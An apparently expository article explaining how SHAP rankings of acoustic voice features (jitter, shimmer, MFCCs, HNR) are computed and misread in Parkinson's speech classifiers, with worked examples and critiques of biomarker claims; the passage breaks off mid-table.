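# SHAP rankings of acoustic features in clinical classifiers: what they can and cannot show

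## What are the acoustic features, and how do they reach a clinical classifier?

A clinical speech classifier is a statistical model that uses a voice recording to estimate whether the speaker has a particular illness. Researchers have built such models for Parkinson's disease, dementia, depression and dysarthria (slurred or weak speech caused by damage to the nervous system). For many of these models, a program first reduces each recording to a list of acoustic features, which are numbers such as the average pitch or the variation in loudness. The classifier then computes a probability of illness from that list, without processing the sound itself.

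A doctor who sees only a classifier's probability can't tell what produced it. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a popular way to explain such predictions. It divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the features, and each feature's share is its SHAP value. Averaging a feature's absolute SHAP values over many recordings gives one score per feature, and sorting the scores gives a ranking. Papers on voice and disease now routinely include these rankings and often call the top features biomarkers, meaning measurable signs of the disease. Whether that label fits depends partly on what the features are and how the data reach the classifier.

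### Pitch, jitter and shimmer

The usual test sound is a sustained vowel, an "aaah" that the speaker holds at as steady a pitch as possible for as long as possible. *Suitability of dysphonia measurements for telemonitoring of Parkinson's disease* (Little, McSharry and colleagues, 2009) uses it instead of reading aloud because a held vowel brings out faults in vocal fold vibration without the complications of articulation and language. About 90% of people with Parkinson's have some vocal impairment, according to research cited in the paper.

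The vocal folds are two bands of tissue in the larynx that open and close a hundred or more times a second. Software estimates the pitch, marks where each cycle begins, and stores the cycles' durations (T₁ to T_N) and amplitudes (A₁ to A_N). Little and colleagues did this with Praat, a free speech-analysis program. They discarded the second half of every recording because a speaker running out of breath sounds disordered even when healthy.

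Pitch, or fundamental frequency (F0), is the number of cycles per second. It varies with sex and from person to person, and Little and colleagues left absolute F0 out of their own classifier for that reason. Jitter is the variation in cycle length from one cycle to the next. The manual page for Praat's *PointProcess*, the object that holds the cycle marks, gives the formula for the commonest version, local jitter:

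$$\text{local jitter} = \frac{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} |T_i - T_{i-1}|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

The top line is the average change between neighbouring cycles and the bottom line is the average cycle length, so the result is a proportion. Shimmer is the same calculation on the amplitudes, as in the definition of local shimmer in Praat's *Voice 3. Shimmer* (2003):

$$\text{local shimmer} = \frac{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} |A_i - A_{i-1}|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i}$$

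Listeners hear jitter and shimmer as roughness, breathiness or hoarseness, according to Aalto University's *Jitter and shimmer*, a chapter of an online textbook.

Both measures come in several variants, and the variants are re-averagings of the same cycle data. Praat's *Voice 2. Jitter* lists five for jitter. Absolute jitter is local jitter without the division, in seconds. RAP (relative average perturbation) compares each cycle with the average of itself and its two neighbours, and PPQ (period perturbation quotient) does so over five cycles. DDP (difference of differences of periods) takes the change from one cycle to the next and measures how much that change itself changes. Written out for a single cycle, before averaging and dividing by the mean period, RAP and DDP are

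$$\text{RAP term} = \left|T_i - \frac{T_{i-1}+T_i+T_{i+1}}{3}\right| = \frac{|2T_i - T_{i-1} - T_{i+1}|}{3}$$

$$\text{DDP term} = |(T_{i+1}-T_i)-(T_i-T_{i-1})| = |2T_i - T_{i-1} - T_{i+1}|$$

DDP is exactly three times RAP for any voice. For example, four cycles lasting 8.0, 8.1, 7.9 and 8.0 milliseconds give a local jitter of 1.67%, a RAP of 1.25% and a DDP of 3.75%.

Shimmer has a corresponding set of measures. APQ3, APQ5 and APQ11 (amplitude perturbation quotients) compare each amplitude with a local average over three, five or eleven cycles. A decibel version puts local shimmer on a logarithmic scale, and DDA is three times APQ3, just as DDP is three times RAP. *A robust Parkinson's disease detection model based on time-varying synaptic efficacy function* (Das, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) tabulates feature values from a public Parkinson's dataset. Among patients, the median DDP is about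 three times the median RAP (0.00853 and 0.00284), and the median DDA is about three times the median APQ3 (0.04451 and 0.01484).

### Noise, the spectrum and the nonlinear measures

The harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR) is the ratio, in decibels, of the energy in the repeating part of the sound to the energy in the rest. An HNR of 20 dB means about 99% of the energy is in the repeating part. Breathy and hoarse voices have a lower HNR. Some datasets also include the inverse ratio, NHR.

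Cepstral peak prominence (CPP) measures a similar property without marking individual cycles. The spectrum of a clear voice has a peak at each multiple of F0. Taking a second spectrum, this time of the logarithm of the first, turns these evenly spaced peaks into a single peak. CPP is the height of that peak above the background, and breathiness lowers it.

Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) summarise the overall shape of the spectrum. The program cuts the recording into short frames, computes each frame's power spectrum, adds up the power in bands that follow the mel scale (which approximates how people hear pitch), takes logarithms, and applies a discrete cosine transform. The transform expresses the band values as a sum of cosine curves, from broad to fine, and each coefficient is the weight of one curve. Studies usually then average each coefficient over all frames, producing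 columns with names like MFCC_11_mean.

Researchers disagree about what MFCCs mean physically, which matters when one of them tops a ranking. Arora, Baghai-Ravary and Tsanas (2019), in *Developing a large scale population screening tool*, write that the coefficients have no clear physical interpretation and connect them loosely with movements of the tongue and lips. Vizza, Di Ponio and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Speech and Vocal Signals Hidden Secrets*, link them to irregular or incomplete closure of the vocal folds. Rashidi, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Pilot Study Employing a Machine Learning Approach as a Potential Method*, interpret more negative values as more energy at high frequencies. That last interpretation fits the first coefficient, which contrasts low bands with high ones. The eleventh is the weight of a fine ripple across the whole spectrum, and it is hard to see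 how that relates to the larynx.

Jitter and shimmer are measured from identifiable cycles in the voice, which a badly disordered voice may not have. In *Exploiting Nonlinear Recurrence and Fractal Scaling Properties for Voice Disorder Detection*, Little, McSharry and colleagues (2007) designed two measures that don't require such cycles.

Recurrence period density entropy (RPDE) treats each sample of the sound, together with a few earlier samples at a fixed spacing, as a point in space. A steady vowel then becomes a path that goes round nearly the same loop in every cycle. For each point the algorithm measures how long the path takes to return to within a small distance, and it collects these return times into a distribution P(T). The feature is the entropy (a measure of spread) of that distribution, divided by its largest possible value:

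$$\text{RPDE} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{T_{max}} P(i)\ln P(i)}{\ln T_{max}}$$

A perfectly periodic sound gives 0 and pure noise gives a value near 1.

Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) is used to measure breath noise. It computes a running total of the signal, cuts it into windows of L samples, fits a straight line in each window and measures the typical deviation F(L) from the line. It repeats this for several window lengths. If F(L) grows in proportion to L raised to some power α, then α is the scaling exponent, which a final formula rescales to between 0 and 1. Breathy voices tend to have higher values. Using only RPDE and DFA, a simple classifier separated normal from disordered voices with 91.8% accuracy on a database of 707 recordings. The database covered organic, neurological and traumatic voice disorders, so a high value on either measure suggests a disordered voice of almost any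 origin.

Pitch period entropy (PPE) came two years later and was designed for Parkinson's from the start. Healthy voices also have a smooth vibrato and a tiny tremor, which ordinary jitter measures cannot distinguish from a loss of control. Little and colleagues converted pitch to semitones to make high and low voices comparable, filtered out the smooth variation, and took the entropy of what was left.

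### Ready-made feature sets

Researchers can choose features individually or use a standard set. The extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (eGeMAPS) has 88 features, which voice researchers selected for their theoretical relevance and their record in earlier studies. The ComParE set, from an annual challenge in computational paralinguistics, has 6,373, most of them statistics such as means, percentiles and slopes computed over frame-by-frame measurements. The openSMILE toolkit computes both sets. A chart of the top twenty features from a ComParE model leaves out more than 99% of the inputs.

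### The Oxford Parkinson's dataset

The recordings of Little and colleagues became the standard practice data for this field. The entry for UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Oxford Parkinson's Disease Detection Dataset* (2008) describes 195 sustained vowels from 31 people, 23 of them with Parkinson's. Each person contributed about six recordings. Each recording is a row, with a column for the speaker's name, a column for diagnosis, and 22 feature columns:

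| Family | Columns | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch | average, highest and lowest F0 | 3 |
| Jitter | Jitter(%), Jitter(Abs), RAP, PPQ, DDP | 5 |
| Shimmer | Shimmer, Shimmer(dB), APQ3, APQ5, APQ (11-point), DDA | 6 |
| Noise | NHR, HNR | 2 |
| Nonlinear, whole signal | RPDE, DFA, D2 (correlation dimension, a measure of complexity) | 3 |
| Nonlinear, pitch variation | spread1, spread2, PPE | 3 |

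Half the columns are jitter or shimmer. Two of them, DDP and DDA, carry no information beyond RAP and APQ3, and the remaining variants overlap heavily. Little and colleagues expected this overlap and dropped one of every pair with a correlation above 0.95 before training their own model. Many of the columns have the prefix "MDVP", after a commercial voice analysis program, although Praat produced the numbers. The prefix marks equivalent measures, but jitter and shimmer from the two programs are not always directly comparable, according to Praat's *Voice 5. Comparison with other programs*.

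Researchers train a classifier on some of the rows and test it on the others. They can divide this dataset in two ways. A recording-wise split shuffles the 195 rows and sends, say, 70% to training and 30% to testing, regardless of speaker. A speaker-wise split keeps all of a person's recordings on the same side. With about six recordings per speaker, a random 70/30 shuffle puts about 27 of the 31 speakers on both sides, so most test recordings come from speakers who are also in the training set, which can inflate the results. A speaker-wise split avoids this, but the dataset has only eight healthy people, and a 30% test set would contain two or three of them.

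### From recording to "biomarker"

These studies mostly use general-purpose classifiers. A random forest averages many decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data and a random choice of features. Gradient boosting, as in XGBoost and LightGBM, also combines trees, but adds them one at a time, each to correct the remaining errors. A support vector machine separates the two groups with the boundary that has the widest margin, and can use a curved boundary when a straight one fits badly.

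Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Non-invasive detection of Parkinson's disease based on speech analysis*, followed the standard workflow on the Oxford data. They randomly split the 195 recordings into 137 for training and 58 for testing. Significance tests, a correlation filter and LASSO (a regression method that shrinks weak features to zero) cut the 22 features to 11. They trained eight kinds of classifier, and the random forest performed best. The results table gives its AUC on the test recordings as 0.936, though the abstract gives 0.98. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient's recording above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) They computed SHAP values for the forest and concluded that the 11-point APQ, DFA and NHR may reflect early changes in Parkinson's, "providing new biomarkers for early clinical screening".

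The word "early" is hardly justified, since some of the patients had been diagnosed up to 28 years before the recording. In the SHAP results, lower shimmer pushed the model towards Parkinson's, even though the paper's patients had higher shimmer on average than the healthy group (0.034 against 0.018). The paper also lists average pitch as a sign of Parkinson's both when it is high and when it is low.

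Rashidi and colleagues collected 189 recordings of a held "aaah" over six months from eight patients and eight healthy people. They cut these into 777 segments of 2.5 seconds and extracted jitter, shimmer, pitch, RPDE and MFCCs. They then used SHAP to select the 20 highest-ranked features for training the final classifiers. MFCC_11_mean ranked first, followed by MFCC_10_mean and mean F0. A neural network reached 95% accuracy. The researchers call the selected features vocal biomarkers, but they acknowledge that they split the data by recording and ask for validation by participant before anyone relies on the figures.

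Vizza and colleagues analyzed vowels and running speech from 122 people, some with Parkinson's, some with multiple sclerosis and some healthy. Running speech let them add features of articulation, such as the area a speaker's vowels cover on a chart of resonances. Only two of their 28 features were MFCC features, a mean and a median, and these ranked highest by SHAP in an XGBoost model with 98% accuracy. They present the ranking as a way to identify neurological biomarkers.

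### What a reader may take from the ranking

A line at the top of such a chart, "MFCC 11" for instance, invites several different conclusions. They are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence:

- The model's output depends heavily on this feature. This is closest to what the SHAP calculation measures.
- The feature is useful, so that a model without it would make more mistakes. The companion claim is that a feature at the bottom can go, which is how Rashidi and colleagues used their ranking.
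- The feature matters more than the one below it, and would still do so with other patients or after retraining.
- High values of the feature, or low ones, go with the illness. The shimmer result of Xu and colleagues shows that the model and the patients can point in opposite directions.
- The feature responds to the disease, and would do so with another microphone, in another clinic and in people of another age.
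- The feature is a biomarker, a measurement that indicates the disease process itself and that a clinic could use to screen or follow patients.

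## How is a SHAP value computed for one recording?

Suppose a classifier's average output is a 0.50 probability of Parkinson's disease, and for one patient's "aaah" it gives 0.80. The SHAP values for that recording divide the extra 0.30 among its features. Any assumptions made in dividing it also affect the ranking.

### Shapley's rule for dividing a payoff

The method comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to work out what each player in a cooperative game can expect to gain from playing (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). Shapley (1967) later described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*.

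Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the rule with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come in. Imagine the employees arriving one at a time, in random order. Each one gets the rise in profit that follows their arrival. That rise depends on who is already there, so the rule averages it over every possible order of arrival. As a formula:

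$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

- $\phi_i$ is the share of player *i*.
- $N$ is the set of all players and $n$ is their number.
- $S$ is a group that doesn't include *i*, and $|S|$ is its size. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.
- $v(S)$ is the payoff when only the members of $S$ take part, so the square bracket is what *i* adds by joining them.
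- The fraction is the proportion of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Others had already used Shapley's rule to explain models. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature, and that Shapley's rule is the only way to set these values that satisfies three desirable properties (local accuracy, missingness and consistency). They named the per-feature numbers SHAP values.

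For a recording $x$ and a classifier $f$, $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the features in $S$ are known. With every feature known, that is the ordinary prediction $f(x)$. With none known, it is the average prediction, written $\phi_0$. Whatever the order, the steps lead from $\phi_0$ to $f(x)$, so the shares always add up to the gap:

$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n = f(x) - \phi_0$$

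### A worked example with three features

Take a classifier that uses only jitter (J), harmonics-to-noise ratio (H) and pitch (F). For one recording, its outputs with each set of known features are:

| Known features | none | J | H | F | J, H | J, F | H, F | J, H, F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Three features can arrive in six orders. In the order J, H, F, jitter raises the output from 0.50 to 0.60, HNR raises it to 0.70 and pitch raises it to 0.80, so each adds 0.10. The other orders give different steps:

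| Order | J adds | H adds | F adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J, H, F | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| J, F, H | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| H, J, F | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| H, F, J | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| F, J, H | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| F, H, J | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **0.117** | **0.142** | **0.042** |

The unrounded averages sum to 0.30, the gap between 0.80 and 0.50. The formula gives the same result without listing orders. For jitter, the empty group and the group {H, F} each have weight 1/3, and {H} and {F} each have weight 1/6:

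$$\phi_J = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.05) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.15) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.15) = 0.117$$

Knowing pitch alone leaves the classifier's output at 0.50. Pitch gets its SHAP value of 0.042 entirely from its interaction with jitter, because the same pitch affects the output differently once the jitter is known. Shapley's rule splits such joint effects among the features involved, but the resulting SHAP value doesn't show how much of it came from them. A feature that always adds 0.042, whatever else is known, would have the same SHAP value.

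### What "without a feature" means

Not all of the eight outputs in the table can be computed directly, because a trained classifier needs a value for every feature and can't make a prediction from jitter alone.

One solution is to train a separate classifier for every set of features. The 22 columns of the Oxford Parkinson's dataset would need about 4.2 million classifiers, and the result would describe all of them instead of the one being explained. Another is to put a fixed value in the empty columns, but the choice of value is arbitrary. Zero is a natural default for software, but a voice can't have a pitch of 0 Hz. Chen and colleagues give an example of a model that includes sex as a feature. When zero is the fixed value, coding men as 0 gives sex a share of zero and coding men as 1 gives it a share of −10, although the two models make identical predictions.

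SHAP therefore fills the empty columns with many values in turn and averages the model's outputs. The two main ways of choosing those values give different value functions. In the formulas below, $x_S$ is this recording's values on the known features, $\bar{S}$ is the set of unknown features, and $X$ is a randomly chosen recording.

**Interventional SHAP** fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones:

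$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big] \approx \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f(x_S, b_{\bar{S}})$$

Here $B$ is the background data, a sample of recordings that supplies the replacement values. To find the output with only jitter known, the software keeps the patient's jitter, copies HNR and pitch from a background recording, and runs the classifier. It repeats this for every background recording and averages the outputs. HNR and pitch come from the same background recording each time, so they stay consistent with each other, but not necessarily with the patient's jitter.

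**Conditional SHAP** fills in the unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

When only jitter is known, the model's output can be defined as its average output for recordings that have the patient's jitter. This definition is sensible but very hard to compute. Chen and colleagues point out that few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, and each further known feature leaves fewer matches. Among 195 voice recordings there will usually be none. The software then needs a second model of how the features vary together, such as a multivariate normal distribution or a neural network, and the quality of that model is hard to check.

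The two value functions give the same SHAP values when the features are independent, and in general only then (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Voice features are far from independent, so the conditional version can give a nonzero SHAP value to a feature the classifier never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function, then approximated it by assuming independent features, which turns it into the interventional function. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional function is the right definition, not just an approximation. They reason that a classifier's inputs cause its output, so the way to measure an input's effect is to change that input and leave the others alone. On this view, trying to improve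 SHAP with better conditional estimates is a mistake. Chen and colleagues see a use for both functions. The interventional one describes what the model computes, and the conditional one describes what information its output depends on.

The interventional version is more common in practice, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025). The word "interventional" can mislead in a clinical paper, because the method changes the feature values given to the classifier, not anything about the patient.

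### Recordings that no voice could produce

Mixing values from two people has an awkward side effect. Suppose a patient has a local jitter of 1.50%, a RAP of 0.80% and a DDP of 2.40%, and a background recording from a healthy speaker has 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.60%. Interventional filling then runs the classifier on rows like these:

| Known from the patient | Jitter | RAP | DDP | Could a voice produce it? |
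| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 1.50% | 0.80% | 2.40% | Yes, this is the patient |
| Jitter | 1.50% | 0.20% | 0.60% | Not a voice holding a steady note |
| RAP | 0.40% | 0.80% | 0.60% | No |
| Jitter and DDP | 1.50% | 0.20% | 2.40% | No |

High jitter with low RAP is the least implausible of these combinations. RAP cancels out steady changes in cycle length, so a singer's wide, smooth vibrato could produce it, but a patient trying to hold one pitch is very unlikely to. The last two rows contradict the definitions, because DDP is always three times RAP, and in a recording with many cycles RAP can't be more than about two-thirds of local jitter.

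These rows make up a large part of the calculation. When features are added in random order, any feature outside the jitter family, such as HNR, falls between RAP and DDP one time in three. The software then measures HNR's contribution on rows where one of the pair comes from the patient and the other from someone else. The Oxford data have five jitter columns, and HNR is added after some of them and before others in two-thirds of the orders.

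A random forest still returns a probability for such a row, because every row ends up in some leaf of every tree. But the training data contained nothing similar, so there is no reason to expect that probability to be accurate. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a model that has two features and their product as a third. If the product is filled in separately, it almost never equals the two features multiplied together. The paper also describes an attack that exploits this weakness, using models that discriminate illegally on real people but behave differently on the artificial rows that KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations look fair. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function in which a feature clearly affects the output, yet its SHAP value is zero at every real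 data point.

Those cases were designed to fail. They show that the distortion has no upper limit in principle, but not how large it is for an ordinary forest trained to detect Parkinson's from voice recordings. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22, because the conditional version avoids impossible rows only by adding a second model that can itself be wrong.

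### KernelSHAP: sampling and regression

With three features there are eight sets to evaluate, but with 22 there are 4.2 million. If there are 100 background recordings, each set takes 100 predictions, so software needs a shortcut to avoid making over 400 million predictions for one recording.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same 2017 paper, works with any kind of model:

1. Draw a sample of feature sets.
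2. For each set $S$, fill in the unknown features from the background data and average the outputs to get $v(S)$.
3. Find the numbers $\phi_i$ for which $\phi_0$ plus the sum of $\phi_i$ over the known features comes closest to $v(S)$ across all the sampled sets. This is a linear regression, and it has to match the average prediction and the full prediction exactly.
4. Report the regression coefficients as the SHAP values.

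The regression recovers Shapley's shares only if each set has the right weight in it:

$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weights are largest for sets with very few features or nearly all of them. With 22 features, a set of one has a weight of 0.045 and a set of eleven has a weight of about 0.0000002.

The three-feature example is small enough to solve by hand. All six sets of one or two features have the same weight, 1/3. The coefficients must add up to 0.30, so each set of two also implies a value for the missing feature. J and H together raise the output by 0.20, which leaves 0.10 for F. Each feature thus has two estimates:

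| Feature | Estimate from the feature alone | Estimate from the other two | Average | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| H | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| F | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.042 |

The averages sum to 0.325, which is 0.025 too much. The regression subtracts a third of the excess from each average, which gives the same SHAP values as before.

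With many features, KernelSHAP relies on a sample of feature sets, so its values vary somewhat from run to run. By default, the Python library SHAP uses 2,048 evaluations plus two per feature. For the 22 Oxford columns that is 2,092, or about 0.05% of all possible sets. According to its *Kernel SHAP* documentation, the R package kernelshap calculates exact values for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling beyond that.

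Since version 0.47.0 of the SHAP Python library, released in March 2025, KernelSHAP by default picks ten features for each recording and gives the rest a value of zero. In the Oxford data, which has 22 features, at least 12 therefore get zero in each recording unless the researcher changes the `l1_reg` setting. The ten can differ between recordings, so a feature that often narrowly misses selection looks weaker in the average than it is. If a paper reports only that SHAP values were computed with KernelSHAP, readers can't tell which selection rule applied.

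### TreeSHAP: exact values for trees

TreeSHAP works only on models built from decision trees, such as random forests and XGBoost, and uses their structure to avoid sampling. It computes each feature's Shapley value one tree at a time and then combines the results. This works because a feature's Shapley value in a sum of trees is the sum of its values in each tree.

In an invented example, a small decision tree is trained on 100 recordings. The 60 with low jitter go to a leaf with output 0.20. The tree splits the 40 with high jitter by HNR: 30 have low HNR and go to a leaf with output 0.90, and 10 have high HNR and go to a leaf with output 0.50. The recording to explain has high jitter and low HNR, so its output is 0.90. The average output over all 100 recordings is 0.44, and the SHAP values divide the difference of 0.46 between jitter and HNR.

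**The interventional form** compares the recording with one background recording at a time. At a split where both take the same branch, the feature makes no difference. Where they take different branches, the algorithm follows both, marking the recording's branch as requiring the feature to be known and the background recording's branch as requiring it to be unknown. A leaf with output $z$ that requires $a$ known and $b$ unknown features adds $z\,(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$ to the share of each known feature and subtracts $z\,a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$ from the share of each unknown one.

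This example compares the patient with a background recording that has low jitter and high HNR. The 0.90 leaf is reached only when both features are known, so it adds 0.45 to each. The 0.50 leaf is reached only when jitter is known and HNR is unknown, so it adds 0.25 to jitter and subtracts 0.25 from HNR. The 0.20 leaf is reached only when jitter is unknown, so it subtracts 0.20 from jitter. The totals are 0.50 for jitter and 0.20 for HNR, which sum to the difference between the patient's prediction of 0.90 and the background recording's 0.20. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives the first complete proof that the procedure is correct.

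Repeating this for all 100 recordings, and supposing that 15 of the 60 low-jitter recordings also have low HNR, gives:

| Background recording | Number | Its output | Jitter's share | HNR's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High jitter, low HNR | 30 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| High jitter, high HNR | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Low jitter, low HNR | 15 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Low jitter, high HNR | 45 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
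| **Average** | **100** | **0.44** | **0.33** | **0.13** |

These are the exact interventional SHAP values for this background. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background recordings.

**The path-dependent form** needs no background data because it uses the training counts stored in the tree. When it reaches a question about an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training recordings took each. With only jitter known, the output is 30/40 of 0.90 plus 10/40 of 0.50, or 0.80. With only HNR known, it is 40% of 0.90 plus 60% of 0.20, or 0.48. The SHAP value is 0.39 for jitter and 0.07 for HNR.

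The path-dependent form aims at conditional SHAP values, but it is only an approximation. In this example, 45 recordings have low HNR and 30 of those also have high jitter, so the true average output given low HNR is 0.67. The algorithm gets 0.48 because the tree asks about jitter first and stores no record of how jitter varies with HNR. True conditional SHAP values would be 0.30 for jitter and 0.16 for HNR. The same tree and recording therefore have three sets of SHAP values, and HNR's share in one is more than twice its share in another:

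| Version | Jitter | HNR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Exact conditional | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP library's default setting, "auto", has used the interventional form of TreeSHAP if the researcher supplies background data and the path-dependent form otherwise. Many scripts pass only the model, so under this default they get path-dependent values. By default, the values are in units of probability for a scikit-learn random forest and log-odds for an XGBoost classifier.

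### The choice of background data

A SHAP value is always relative to something, because the starting point $\phi_0$ is the average output over the background data. Sarpong and Commey sum up the role of this reference in the question "Compared to what?" The invented tree shows how much turns on it. Here are the interventional values for the same recording with three different backgrounds:

| Background data | Average output | Jitter | HNR |
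| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 recordings | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Only the 45 with low jitter and high HNR | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Only the 40 with high jitter | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |

All three rows are correct. The top row shows why the recording's output is above the average for the whole group, and the middle row shows why it is above the average for clear, steady voices. The bottom row compares the recording with those of people who also have high jitter, so jitter's share is zero.

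For a linear model, the interventional SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the recording's value and the background average, $\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, so it depends on the background chosen. If a model lowers its score by 0.002 for each extra hertz of pitch, and a woman's average pitch is 200 Hz, her SHAP value for pitch is −0.08 against a mixed background averaging 160 Hz and zero against a background of women averaging 200 Hz. A researcher who wants to know what sets a patient apart from healthy people of the same sex and age has to use background recordings from such people.

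About three-quarters of the recordings in the Oxford dataset come from patients, so the average output of a reasonably accurate classifier will be near 0.75. The SHAP values would then sum to 0.20 for a patient's recording with an output of 0.95, and to −0.70 for a healthy speaker's recording with an output of 0.05. Most of the large SHAP values would therefore come from the eight healthy speakers.

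SHAP software comes with some guidance on how large the background should be, but little on who should be in it. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random recordings for interventional TreeSHAP. For KernelSHAP, it suggests the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a k-means summary (a few typical recordings) for larger ones. If the researcher supplies no background data, the R package kernelshap uses 200 random rows from the recordings being explained, or all of them if there are fewer. The Python library may use only part of the background it is given. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0 started logging a message when that happens.

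### What the axioms guarantee

Papers often justify SHAP by its mathematical guarantees. Shapley's rule is the only way of dividing a payoff that satisfies all of the following:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the whole payoff, which here is the prediction minus the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same share.
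- **Dummy.** A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each feature's share is the sum of its two shares. TreeSHAP depends on this.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same unique answer from a slightly different list of properties. One of these is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, that feature's share can't fall.

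Some rival methods lack these guarantees, but the guarantees apply to the payoffs $v(S)$, which depend on how the software fills in unknown features. Janzing and colleagues give an example in which a model outputs the first of two features. Each feature is 0 or 1 equally often, and the two are always equal in the data. For a case where both are 1, interventional SHAP gives the first feature 0.50 and the second zero. Conditional SHAP gives each 0.25, although the model doesn't use the second feature. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because learning the second feature changes the expected output under the conditional payoff function.

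Despite the symmetry property, two features that a model treats identically can get different credit even when their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues discuss a model that adds two independent features, both with the value 2. If 2 is common for one feature and rare for the other, the feature for which it is rare gets more credit. They consider this reasonable because the rarer value moves the output further from its average. A large SHAP value can therefore come from an unusual recording as well as from a heavy weight in the model.

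So the axioms determine how to divide the prediction once the model, the list of features, and the value function with its background data are fixed. The researcher has to choose these on other grounds, and Sarpong and Commey ask studies to report such choices alongside the results. The formula also does not use the speaker's actual diagnosis. If the recording with an output of 0.80 came from a healthy person, the SHAP values for jitter, HNR and pitch would still be 0.117, 0.142 and 0.042.

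## What do the bar plot and the beeswarm plot show?

For the Oxford Parkinson's dataset, SHAP produces 22 values for each of 195 recordings, or 4,290 in total. A bar plot reduces them to 22, one per feature, while a beeswarm plot draws all 4,290 as dots.

### From SHAP values to a bar

The length of a feature's bar is its mean absolute SHAP value. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, write it as

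$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\varphi_{ij}|$$

Here $\varphi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for recording $i$, and $m$ is the number of recordings explained.

The formula uses absolute values because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. If jitter raises the output by 0.20 for half of the recordings and lowers it by 0.20 for the other half, its plain average is zero, the same as for a feature the model never uses. In a linear model, the plain average is zero for every feature when the background data and the explained recordings are the same.

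There is good reason to read $I_j$ as relevance, because it has the units of the model's output and measures how far the feature typically moves a prediction. A bar of 0.05 on the probability scale means that the feature's contribution averages 5 percentage points in size, whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

However, a bar does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can rank first and have no overall direction. In a version of their construction for voice features, a model's score rises with the square of pitch (so both unusually high and unusually low voices score higher) and rises linearly with jitter. If the two features are independent, normally distributed and standardised, and both terms have a weight of 1, the bars are 0.97 for pitch and 0.80 for jitter. Yet a straight line fitted to the score against pitch is flat. Pitch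 moves this model's output most, but neither "high pitch suggests illness" nor "low pitch suggests illness" would describe the model.

### What the average hides

Take 100 recordings and two features, with SHAP values in log-odds:

| Feature | Effect on the predictions | Mean absolute SHAP value | Root mean square | Largest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | moves all 100 by 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
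| B | moves four by 2.0 and the rest by nothing | 0.08 | 0.40 | 2.0 |

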